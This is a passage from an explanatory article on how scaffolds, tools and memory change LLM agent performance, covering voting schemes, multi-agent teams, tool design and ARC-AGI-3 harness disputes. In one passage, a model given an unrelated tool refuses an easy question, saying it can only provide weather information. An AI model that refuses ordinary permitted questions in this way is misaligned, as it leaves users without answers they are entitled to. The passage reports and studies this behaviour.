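Accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster, so a test that increases the size of the puzzle will appear to show a sudden loss of ability, even though the underlying inaccuracy was there all along. This account fits eight tasks, with some exceptions, but it covers only long repetitive procedures. It does not explain why the models in Apple's experiments failed on a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs and an 11-move solution.

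Newer models can still fail at long problems when they can't run code. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 part of a hidden logical rule and 32 examples of its output. To find the next term, the model had to cancel out the effect of all the terms it already had. Without code, Sol was right ten times out of ten with 15 known terms, and Opus six times. With 127 terms, both were right 3% of the time, and with 255, 1% or less. When they could run code, they scored between 88% and 100% at these two lengths.

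Apple's claim therefore holds in a narrow form. Models that work without tools become unreliable at long, exact procedures, even when they have the method and enough room to write out the answer. This doesn't show that they lack general reasoning ability, since most people would also fail to cancel 255 terms in 32 examples by hand. Koplow and colleagues themselves cite reported solutions to previously unsolved problems, such as OpenAI's 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to solve problems unlike those in their training data.

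### A million moves without an error

If long procedures fail because errors accumulate, a scaffold can help by starting fresh at every step and correcting errors as they occur. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this approach to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning.

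Each model call covered a single move. The prompt contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to output the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold called the model repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, then passed the position from that answer to the next step. It discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.

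If an answer is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, which is the worst case, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of a perfect solution is the chance of choosing the right move at one step, raised to the power of the number of steps. If each sampled move has a 99% chance of being right and a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the chance of solving the full 20-disk puzzle without an error is about 34%. Requiring a lead of four votes raises it to 99%. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks don't cost much more per step. Asking for several moves per call would cost far more, because a vote would then count toward the right answer only if every move in it was right.

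GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per thousand moves, so k = 3 was enough, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake. The errors were not fully independent, since two wrong votes on the same move occurred more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding bad replies reduced this clustering of errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, perhaps because the model had got stuck in looping, confused reasoning. A parser that tried to repair badly formatted answers made the clustering worse because it let more of these replies into the vote.

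Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided the puzzle into stages, without success. But their model had to produce several moves at a time, the standard prompt they adapted gave the rules but no strategy, and nothing corrected the model's errors.

Meyerson and colleagues built both the strategy and the division into steps into their scaffold, so the result doesn't show whether the model could find a method itself. They acknowledge that a short program would solve the puzzle almost instantly. The method should suit work that people already know how to divide into small steps with definite answers, such as entering invoices. It is harder to apply to a legal brief, because no two drafts will match exactly and the scaffold would need another way to count votes. Meyerson and colleagues have also tried letting agents divide up a problem themselves, with promising early results on multiplying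 large numbers.

### Plans, roles and teams

In ordinary use, an agent usually has to work out the steps for itself. In one common design, the first call writes a plan, and later calls carry out its steps one at a time. Each call has less text to deal with, and the user can correct the plan before the agent acts on it. However, an error in the plan affects everything after it, and the first results may show that the plan was wrong, so the scaffold needs to allow revisions.

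Another design divides a task among a planner, a worker and a checker, which can all be the same model with different prompts. As in the formula for repeated tries, the checker is useful only if it accepts right answers much more often than wrong ones. A checker that runs a test gets information the worker did not have, while one that only rereads the answer may repeat the worker's mistake.

Several agents can also work in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the scaffold joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and reviewed work. Decentralised teams discussed the task in rounds, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The prompts and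 tools were the same throughout, and a team had the same total number of iterations as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

The table shows a single agent's average score on each benchmark and how much higher or lower than that the best and worst teams scored.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
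| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average the teams did about as well as a single agent (−0.3%), but results varied by task. A financial question can be divided into parts. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each action depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary. The discussion used up iterations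 that the agents needed for the task.

Some of these results reflect the design of the teams more than teamwork in general. The independent teams, which did worst on five of the six benchmarks, never voted or compared answers. The software and command-line benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little. The total budget was fixed, so the results do not show what happens when someone adds agents without reducing the work each one does.

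Larger teams take more effort to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in teams building web applications, agents used the fewest tokens each when there were about eight of them. Beyond that, both the tokens per agent and the total kept rising. These figures measure only token use, so a larger team could still be worthwhile if it built a better application.

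Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The journal version of their study is named after this result, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The threshold is only approximate, since a single agent solved 63% of the office tasks and the best kind of team still improved on that. The statistical model behind the threshold also explains only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. But the pattern makes sense, because a strong agent leaves fewer errors for its teammates to fix, while coordinating them takes as much work as before. A developer who built a team of agents around last year's model should therefore check whether this year's model does better alone.

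## What do tools add?

A tool gives the model information from outside itself, such as the result of a calculation, a web page or an error message, whereas voting, planning and repeated tries mostly recombine text the model has already produced. A tool can take a model from nearly always failing a task to nearly always completing it, but only if the tool suits both the task and the model.

### Acting and observing

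Suppose the shop owner wants to know what share of revenue came from customers who ordered more than once. The file lists 4,000 orders, each with a date, an email address and a total. Without tools, the model would have to match thousands of addresses and add thousands of amounts in running text, which is unreliable. With a tool for running code, the work might go like this:

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Result |
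|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The layout of the file is unknown. | Print the first five rows. | Columns for date, email and total |
| 2 | Revenue has to be grouped by email address. | Run a program that does this. | Error: "$1,204.50" is not a number |
| 3 | The totals are stored as text. | Remove dollar signs and commas, then run it again. | 38% |
| 4 | Some addresses may differ only in capital letters. | Convert them all to lower case, then run it again. | 41% |
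| 5 | The figure now covers all repeat customers. | Give the answer. | |

The program's arithmetic was already exact at step 3, but its answer was wrong because it counted some customers twice. No error message showed this, so the model had to think of the possibility itself.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced this loop of acting and observing the result. They gave Google's PaLM-540B a few examples that alternated between written reasoning, actions and results. For factual questions, the model could take three actions: fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

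Access to Wikipedia helped on only one of two tasks. On questions that combine facts from several articles, the loop got 27.4% right, while chain of thought without any tool got 29.4%. On checking whether claims were true, the loop got 60.9% right, against 56.3% for chain of thought. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the answers to the multi-article questions. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of the failures with the loop. But 23% of the loop's failures followed a search that found nothing useful, and the model sometimes kept repeating the same step. The best score on these questions, 35.1%, came from combining the two methods, with the scaffold taking a vote among chain-of-thought answers when the loop had not produced an answer within seven steps.

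*ReAct* also reported large gains in a text game about household tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes these gains to the worked examples, which closely resembled the test tasks, and finds that alternating reasoning with action contributed little. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could lower performance. Current agents depend much less on such examples. Developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent and scaffold design.

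### Exact answers and hidden facts

Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, measured what code execution adds. They generated the records of a fictional company and asked models questions such as what percentage of customers in each size class had an open urgent support ticket. Answering this requires matching 250 customers with 3,000 tickets. Both of their scaffolds could fetch the records, but only one could run code. The table shows how many of 27 questions each model answered correctly.

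| Model | Without code | With code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 24 | +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each model tried each question only once, and the scaffolds had slightly different step limits, but neither could plausibly explain gains of 16 and 21 questions. Without code, a model must read every relevant record into its context window and count in text, whereas a program can go through thousands of records and return three percentages. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nothing, so access to a tool does not help a model that cannot use it well.

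Gruenbaum and colleagues also wrote eight questions for which the obvious record gives the wrong answer. One asks what discount the company owes its customer Dovewood Analytics for poor service. The contract record lists 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five points off for every month in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket, up to fifteen. The tickets show that the customer had reached that limit. A program can easily apply this rule once the agent has found the call. Being able to run code did not increase the number of correct answers for the two models that did best on these questions.

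Real workbooks have similar traps. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) collected 70 requests that professionals wrote about spreadsheets and data files. Agents had a command line, Python, the spreadsheet program LibreOffice and up to an hour per attempt. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median model passed 19.3%. In one task, the agent had to identify which tenancies would change rent. It missed three that qualified only because of break clauses listed on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of the rows. In another workbook, the location of an electrical cabinet appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet.

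These scores probably understate how well agents do on everyday spreadsheet work, because the professionals started from work in which models had already failed them, and an attempt passed only if it met every criterion, about eleven on average. But the scores show that code execution solves only the calculation part of spreadsheet work.

### Tools designed for models

Software for people is often awkward for a model to use. A person can skim past a screen of irrelevant search results, but for a model every line takes up space in the context window and may distract it from what matters. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that models are a new kind of software user and need their own interfaces. They had GPT-4 Turbo fix reported problems in real Python projects. It solved 11.0% of 300 problems with an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% with commands designed for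 it.

The new commands were simple, and each did a fairly large piece of work. The file viewer displayed up to 100 numbered lines and showed how many more lay above and below. If a search found more than 50 results, the tool returned only a suggestion to narrow the query. The editing command replaced a range of lines and then ran a syntax checker. If the edit had broken the code, the tool discarded it and returned the error, so the agent could try again before the mistake led to others. When a command succeeded without printing anything, the scaffold added a message saying so.

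Some plausible tool designs lowered agents' scores. Yang and colleagues tried a search tool that displayed one match at a time, as many text editors do. Agents tended to go through every match until they had used up their budget or context window. They solved 12.0% of the problems, compared with 15.7% when they had no special search tool. Displaying whole files instead of 100 lines at a time also lowered the score, to 12.7%.

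A model also needs to know what a tool is for, since it chooses among tools partly by the names and descriptions in its prompt. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of tool descriptions, recommends keeping them accurate and short while covering the tool's inputs, outputs, errors and side effects.

GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes what can happen when the instructions don't fit the job. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has an agent that checks proposed code changes. Its engineers replaced the agent's search and reading tools with better-maintained ones from another GitHub product, and reviews became more expensive and caught fewer problems. In the logs, the agent was exploring the whole project, because the instructions for the new tools came from a general coding assistant, for which broad exploration often makes sense. A reviewer should start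 from the change and look for specific evidence, such as which other parts of the program call the altered function.

The engineers rewrote the instructions to say this. They also told the agent that after a failed search it should simplify the query or look up the correct file path instead of guessing nearby ones. Reviews then cost about 20% less than before the switch, at the same quality. Similar instructions did not produce the same gain in the general coding assistant, so the wording that works depends on the job as well as the tool.

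### One command line or several tools

The case for specialised tools has weakened since 2024. Some of SWE-agent's developers later released mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python in which the model's only tool is a command line. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 384 of 500 programming tasks with mini-swe-agent and 388 with OpenHands, a much larger scaffold with file editing, web browsing and interactive Python. They conclude that a scaffold's complexity does not predict its effectiveness. Their figures come from published scores, which did not always use the same settings.

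*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a better-controlled comparison, in which three open-weight models attempted the same 642 programming tasks under three scaffolds, with 50 minutes per task. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and set no time limit on individual commands. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

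| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold hardly mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Both solved at least 95% of the tasks under every scaffold, which left little room for a difference, but their scores also varied little on the 51 hardest tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of these, depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. The scaffold mattered more for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Its best and worst scores both came from scaffolds with separate tools, so the number of tools cannot explain why it did badly under Pi.

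The scaffold had a larger effect on token use, at least for one model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million under all three scaffolds. How the agents spent their time depended mainly on the model. GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% of its time on testing, building and automatic code checks, and Kimi K3 spent 30–42%. Inkling spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching. For all three models, runs that included a test after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. Testing may not explain all of this difference, since some tasks are easier both to test and to solve.

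The scaffolds also caused technical problems. Mini-swe-agent's 30-second limit meant that agents had to run long jobs in the background and wait for them. Pi and OpenCode would not install on some of the older test environments until the researchers patched them. Both scaffolds also gave the agent a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grading software used. In 13 of the 5,778 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed, which counted as a failure. Seven of these attempts were by Kimi K3, five under Pi and two under OpenCode. The fault may explain part of the 1.7-point gap between those two scaffolds, which was the only statistically significant difference for either of the stronger models.

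### Can an agent have too many tools?

Every tool takes up space in the prompt and gives the model another way to go wrong. *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* describes a coding assistant that originally had about 40 built-in tools. With all of them available, it sometimes ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly or called ones it didn't need. GitHub's engineers cut the default set to 13, mainly for reading, searching and editing files and running commands. They put the rest into four groups that the model could open when needed. Success rates on programming benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and responses arrived 0.4 seconds sooner on average.

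*We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes an agent that answers questions about company data at Vercel, a web hosting company. Engineers replaced its 17 specialised tools with two, one for running commands and one for querying the database. The agent then answered all five test questions correctly instead of four, and its average time fell from 275 seconds to 77. The speed-up is large, but five questions are too few to establish a gain in accuracy. The engineers say the change worked only because clear, consistently named files already described the data.

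A single unnecessary tool can make a model fail questions it could otherwise answer. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as the currency code for the euro. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when given a related tool that didn't help with the question, such as a currency converter. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool less than 8% of the time. Without a tool, it could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer.

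Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models also seem to handle long lists of tools better. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse with more than 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely coped. Anthropic still advises developers to consider letting the model search for tools as needed once there are ten or more tools.

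Even useful tools can lower performance if they don't suit the work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit documents 20 times in a row. Every second instruction reversed the one before, for example by merging an accounting ledger that the model had just split into categories, so a perfect editor would have ended up with the original document. When GPT 5.4 wrote out the edited files directly, it scored 71.5% for how well it preserved the original. With tools for reading and writing files and running code, it scored 68.3%, and the three other models tested this way also did worse. The edits required an understanding of the text, so a short program could rarely do them, and models using the tools had to process two to five times as much input. Laban and colleagues used a basic scaffold, and a better one might reverse the result.

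### What a default chat product lacks

People who use a chat product get the tools the company has enabled for their plan. In 2025, ChatGPT offered web search and code execution to free users, with tighter limits than for subscribers. Many people with an ordinary account can therefore have a program do a sum, but the product may not actually run one. Users can check by uploading a file with a few thousand rows and a known total, and asking for the total. If the answer is wrong, or changes from one try to the next, the model is probably adding up the numbers in text.

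Users of a default product more often lack a working environment built for the task. The agents that Garre and colleagues tested could take up to 200 turns on one question and had software for recalculating a workbook and viewing it as a person would. GitHub's engineers could read the logs of a failed review and rewrite the tool's instructions. Someone using a chat window usually sees only that the answer is poor, and can change the request but not the tools.

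The user may also have given the model too little information. The agents in Gruenbaum and colleagues' tests could search the company's contracts, support tickets and recorded calls. If an employee uploads only Dovewood Analytics' contract to a chat and asks what discount the customer is owed, the model will answer 0%, however good it is, because the discount was promised in a recorded call that it cannot access.

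## What does memory add?

An agent can also lose information it has already found, because each call to the model starts with only what the scaffold passes to it. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to enter three years of supplier invoices, and at step 12 it works out that one supplier writes dates with the day first. When that supplier comes up again at step 300, whether the agent reads the date correctly depends on what the scaffold has kept from step 12.

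Memory adds little on short tasks, which fit in the context window, but it can greatly improve performance on long ones. Changing how the scaffold handled memory raised one OpenAI model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games from 38.6% to 98.4%, at less than half the cost.

### What a scaffold can keep

Scaffolds use several kinds of memory, often in combination. The rule about dates could get lost in any of them.

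| Kind of memory | What the next call receives | How the rule could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message, tool call and result so far | The history outgrows the context window |
| Notes | Whatever the model chose to write down | The model noted the corrected date and left out the rule |
| Compaction | A shorter version of the history | The summary mentions 290 finished invoices but no suppliers |
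| Retained reasoning | The private reasoning behind earlier steps | It takes up space too, so the scaffold eventually has to cut it |
| Retrieval | Passages that a search finds in a stored record | The agent doesn't search, or searches for the wrong words |
| Instruction and skill files | Text that somebody wrote before the task | Nobody knew about the supplier at the time |

The full history omits nothing, but the model has to process all of it again at every call. If each step adds m tokens, n steps require it to process m + 2m + … + nm = mn(n + 1)/2 tokens. At 1,000 tokens per step, 300 steps produce a history of 300,000 tokens and about 45 million tokens of input. Providers can store intermediate results and charge less for the repeated part, but the history still eventually outgrows the context window.

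The scaffold then has to remove something. With rolling truncation, it drops the oldest messages, so step 12 would be among the first removed. With **compaction**, it replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. Truncation also leaves the window almost full for the rest of the task, which can slightly impair performance, while compaction frees most of the space.

**Retained reasoning** matters because the visible history often leaves out why the agent did something. For example, the model's private reasoning might note that an invoice is dated 13/04 and that this supplier must put the day first, since there is no thirteenth month. The visible output is only the entry "13 April". If the scaffold discards the private reasoning, a later call receives the correct entry with no explanation. Companies tend to hide this reasoning, so outside developers often can't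 copy it into the next prompt and must have the company's server keep it. For OpenAI's models, this means sending the ID of the previous response with each new request.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of memory because an agent has to learn everything about a game while playing it. Each turn, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it isn't given the rules, the goal or even a list of the objects on the screen. It has to work these out by trying actions and seeing what changes.

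The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. ARC Prize compares the agent's actions on each level with a baseline from first-time human players, and 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. An agent that spends actions rediscovering a rule therefore loses marks even if it finishes the level. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the play logs that the average human tester would score only 48% on the 25 public ones. The official scores come from a separate "semi-private" set of 55 games.

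The best model when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 scored only 0.51% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Around that time, ARC Prize reworded its default prompt to explicitly invite the model to write context to carry forward along with each action. Before the change, what a model carried from one turn to the next depended partly on whether it inferred from the prompt that it could leave itself notes.

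### The two settings OpenAI changed

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored a record 7.8% on the semi-private set. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that the score was so low, since the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved an old problem in graph theory. They read its attempts and noticed that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

They traced much of the trouble to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 screens at most. Anything the model had learned before that was lost unless it was in a recent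 note.

OpenAI reran the public games with its own interface, retaining the reasoning and using compaction instead of truncation. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time reasoning before each action and followed more coherent strategies over a whole game. Since OpenAI published one combined result, it is hard to say how much each setting contributed.

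Sol's score roughly tripled when measured on the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the 38.3% next to the official 7.8%, which makes the gain look fivefold, but the 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, which were harder for Sol.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both with notes of the model's own choosing (the Standard setup) and with retained reasoning and compaction (the Provider Adapter). ARC Prize published the score and the total cost of the test at each level of reasoning effort:

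| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 points under the Standard setup and almost nothing under the adapter. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to redo much of the work every turn, so its score drops when it can't reason for long. With the adapter, it can work something out once and use it for the rest of the game.

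More reasoning made the test cheaper, because at higher effort Astra solved games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls and fewer tokens. The adapter saved money even on games that Astra could solve without it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports from ARC Prize's data that across 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

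With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% under the adapter. That setting should leave little or no private reasoning to preserve, so the gain presumably came from something other than preserved reasoning, perhaps a fuller history or a good summary of it. ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. If Astra wrote some of this in its visible output, the adapter could have kept it without any private reasoning.

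The gap has narrowed since, but it is still large. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with the adapter, but scored 70.3% under the Standard setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its adapter and 49.8% under the Standard setup. The two models are therefore 20.5 points apart under the Standard setup and only 2.5 points apart with their adapters, although scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

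### Did the scaffold earn the score?

Constantin's title gives one answer. ARC Prize tested the same model parameters both times, so the extra 36 points at maximum effort must come from the software around the model. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard setup and maximum reasoning, so memory evidently mattered more than reasoning effort. The Standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while each adapter uses features of one company's own service.

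OpenAI responds that the Standard setup withholds something its models are built to use. It trains them with their reasoning retained and with summaries when a conversation gets too long, and it runs them the same way in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. On this view, the official score in July came from running Sol in a way that OpenAI's own products don't.

ARC Prize initially defended the common setup as the fair way to compare companies, but it may not have been equally fair to all of them. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, then ruled out scaffolds that are made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed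 for the test. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

Chollet's distinction is close to asking whether a scaffold contains knowledge of the task, and the adapter clearly doesn't. It would preserve reasoning and condense the history in the same way for an agent entering invoices. It also can't turn a weak player into a strong one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's July test and scored 38.3%, on games that seem to have been easier. Replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points under the Standard setup, while adding the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at the same effort. So the title of Constantin's article is an overstatement. Astra can learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as the human baseline, as long as it has access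 to what it has already worked out.

Constantin is right about the comparison that spread when Astra came out, between its 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. The two models were tested under different setups, so the comparison makes Astra's advantage look far bigger than it was. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contributed to this impression by saying in its opening paragraph that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, without mentioning the setup there.

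The Standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model performs when it has to choose what to write down. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 81.2%.

### Programs, files and searchable records

The adapter is a general kind of memory. Other developers have got more out of weaker models by changing the form in which an agent records what it learns. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold called Schema, in which the model writes down each game's rules as a program:

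1. Decide which cells on the screen form objects, and which of their properties to track.
2. Write code that predicts how each action changes those objects.
3. Run the code on the recorded history of the game. If a prediction differs from what happened, revise the code.
4. Use the program to plan a sequence of moves, then carry it out in the real game.
5. If the game does something unexpected, go back and revise.

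With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% under the official setup and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99%. These figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 on the first run, using a higher effort level or a stronger model, and kept the better score. Anyone designing a scaffold could also study the public games.

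A program has an advantage over a summary as memory because the agent can check it. A false rule in a program soon makes a wrong prediction, so it is less likely to go unnoticed for the rest of the task than a false sentence in a summary. But this works only where the world follows fixed rules that a short program can express. Schema's design assumes such a world, so it contains more knowledge of the task than the adapter's does, and Schema would be little help in answering customers' complaints.

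Plain files can also serve as memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC Prize entry that ran a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card, without internet access. Its agents tested ideas with short batches of actions, then recorded confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that lasted from one context window to the next. Recording ruled-out hypotheses is sensible in a game that counts actions, since it keeps the agent from testing the same wrong idea twice. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many choices together, including further training of the model, so we don't know how much the files contributed.

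The winning paper in the same competition used retrieval. Alexis Fox and co-authors gave the model a record of everything it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code. As Faisal describes it, the agent doesn't have to summarise anything in advance or predict what it will need later, because it can look up an old screen when it turns out to matter.

### Files that people write for agents

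Users can also supply memory themselves. Programmers often keep a file called AGENTS.md in a project, which a coding agent reads at the start of every session. It might explain how the code is organised, which tests to run and which tools to use. The shop owner could keep a similar file on suppliers and their date formats, so the agent wouldn't have to rediscover them with every batch of invoices.

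These files don't reliably help coding agents, although companies that sell the agents recommend them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several agents with and without the files, on an established set of programming tasks and on new ones from projects whose developers had written their own files. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by about 3% on average, while developer-written ones raised it by about 4%. Both kinds made the agents roughly a fifth more expensive to run.

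The agents followed the files' instructions to run more tests and read more of the project, but much of this work had nothing to do with the task. Most of what the generated files contained was also available elsewhere in the project, and the files became helpful when the researchers deleted the other documentation. The researchers recommend including only minimal requirements. A file is most useful for facts the agent could not easily find itself, such as a testing command that isn't documented elsewhere.

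A **skill** is a more selective form of the same thing. It is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, sometimes with scripts. The scaffold shows the model only the skill's name and a short description until the model opens it, so an unused skill takes up little space. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested seven combinations of agent and model on 86 tasks in 11 fields. Skills that people had prepared raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, perhaps because models already learn a lot about programming in training.

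Skills lowered the success rate on 16 of the 84 tasks in that comparison. Skills with two or three focused parts did better than comprehensive documentation, much as a short AGENTS.md file would be safer than a long one. When the models had to write their own skills before starting, they gained nothing on average; a model that doesn't know a procedure can't write down the facts it's missing.

A language model can do better if it writes the instructions after trying the task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a scaffold that builds a "playbook" over many tasks. One model call attempts a task, another extracts lessons from its successes and mistakes, and a third turns them into short entries, which ordinary code adds to the playbook. On average, this scored 10.6% higher than other ways of improving a prompt on agent tasks and 8.6% higher on financial ones.

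The scaffold adds entries one at a time because rewriting the whole playbook can destroy it. In one experiment with a method that rewrote everything, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the agent's 63.7% with no notes. Compaction carries the same risk whenever a model decides what to leave out.

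Lessons stored as separate entries can still be wrong from the start. The playbook worked best when the agent could learn from correct answers or from whether its code ran. Without such feedback, the playbook sometimes lowered accuracy because the agent saved its mistakes as advice and followed them on later tasks.

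## How far does the scaffold move a benchmark score, and does the effect shrink as models improve?

Better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by as much as 60 points, but few benchmarks depend so heavily on memory. On other benchmarks, swapping one reasonable scaffold for another usually changes the score by 0 to 15 points. Larger gaps often have a specific cause, such as a missing tool or a command that never finishes. The gap on a benchmark tends to shrink as models master it, but it can be large again on harder tasks.

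### Three scaffolds on the same questions

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining facts. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, gave each model three attempts per question under each scaffold, and registered predictions before collecting data.

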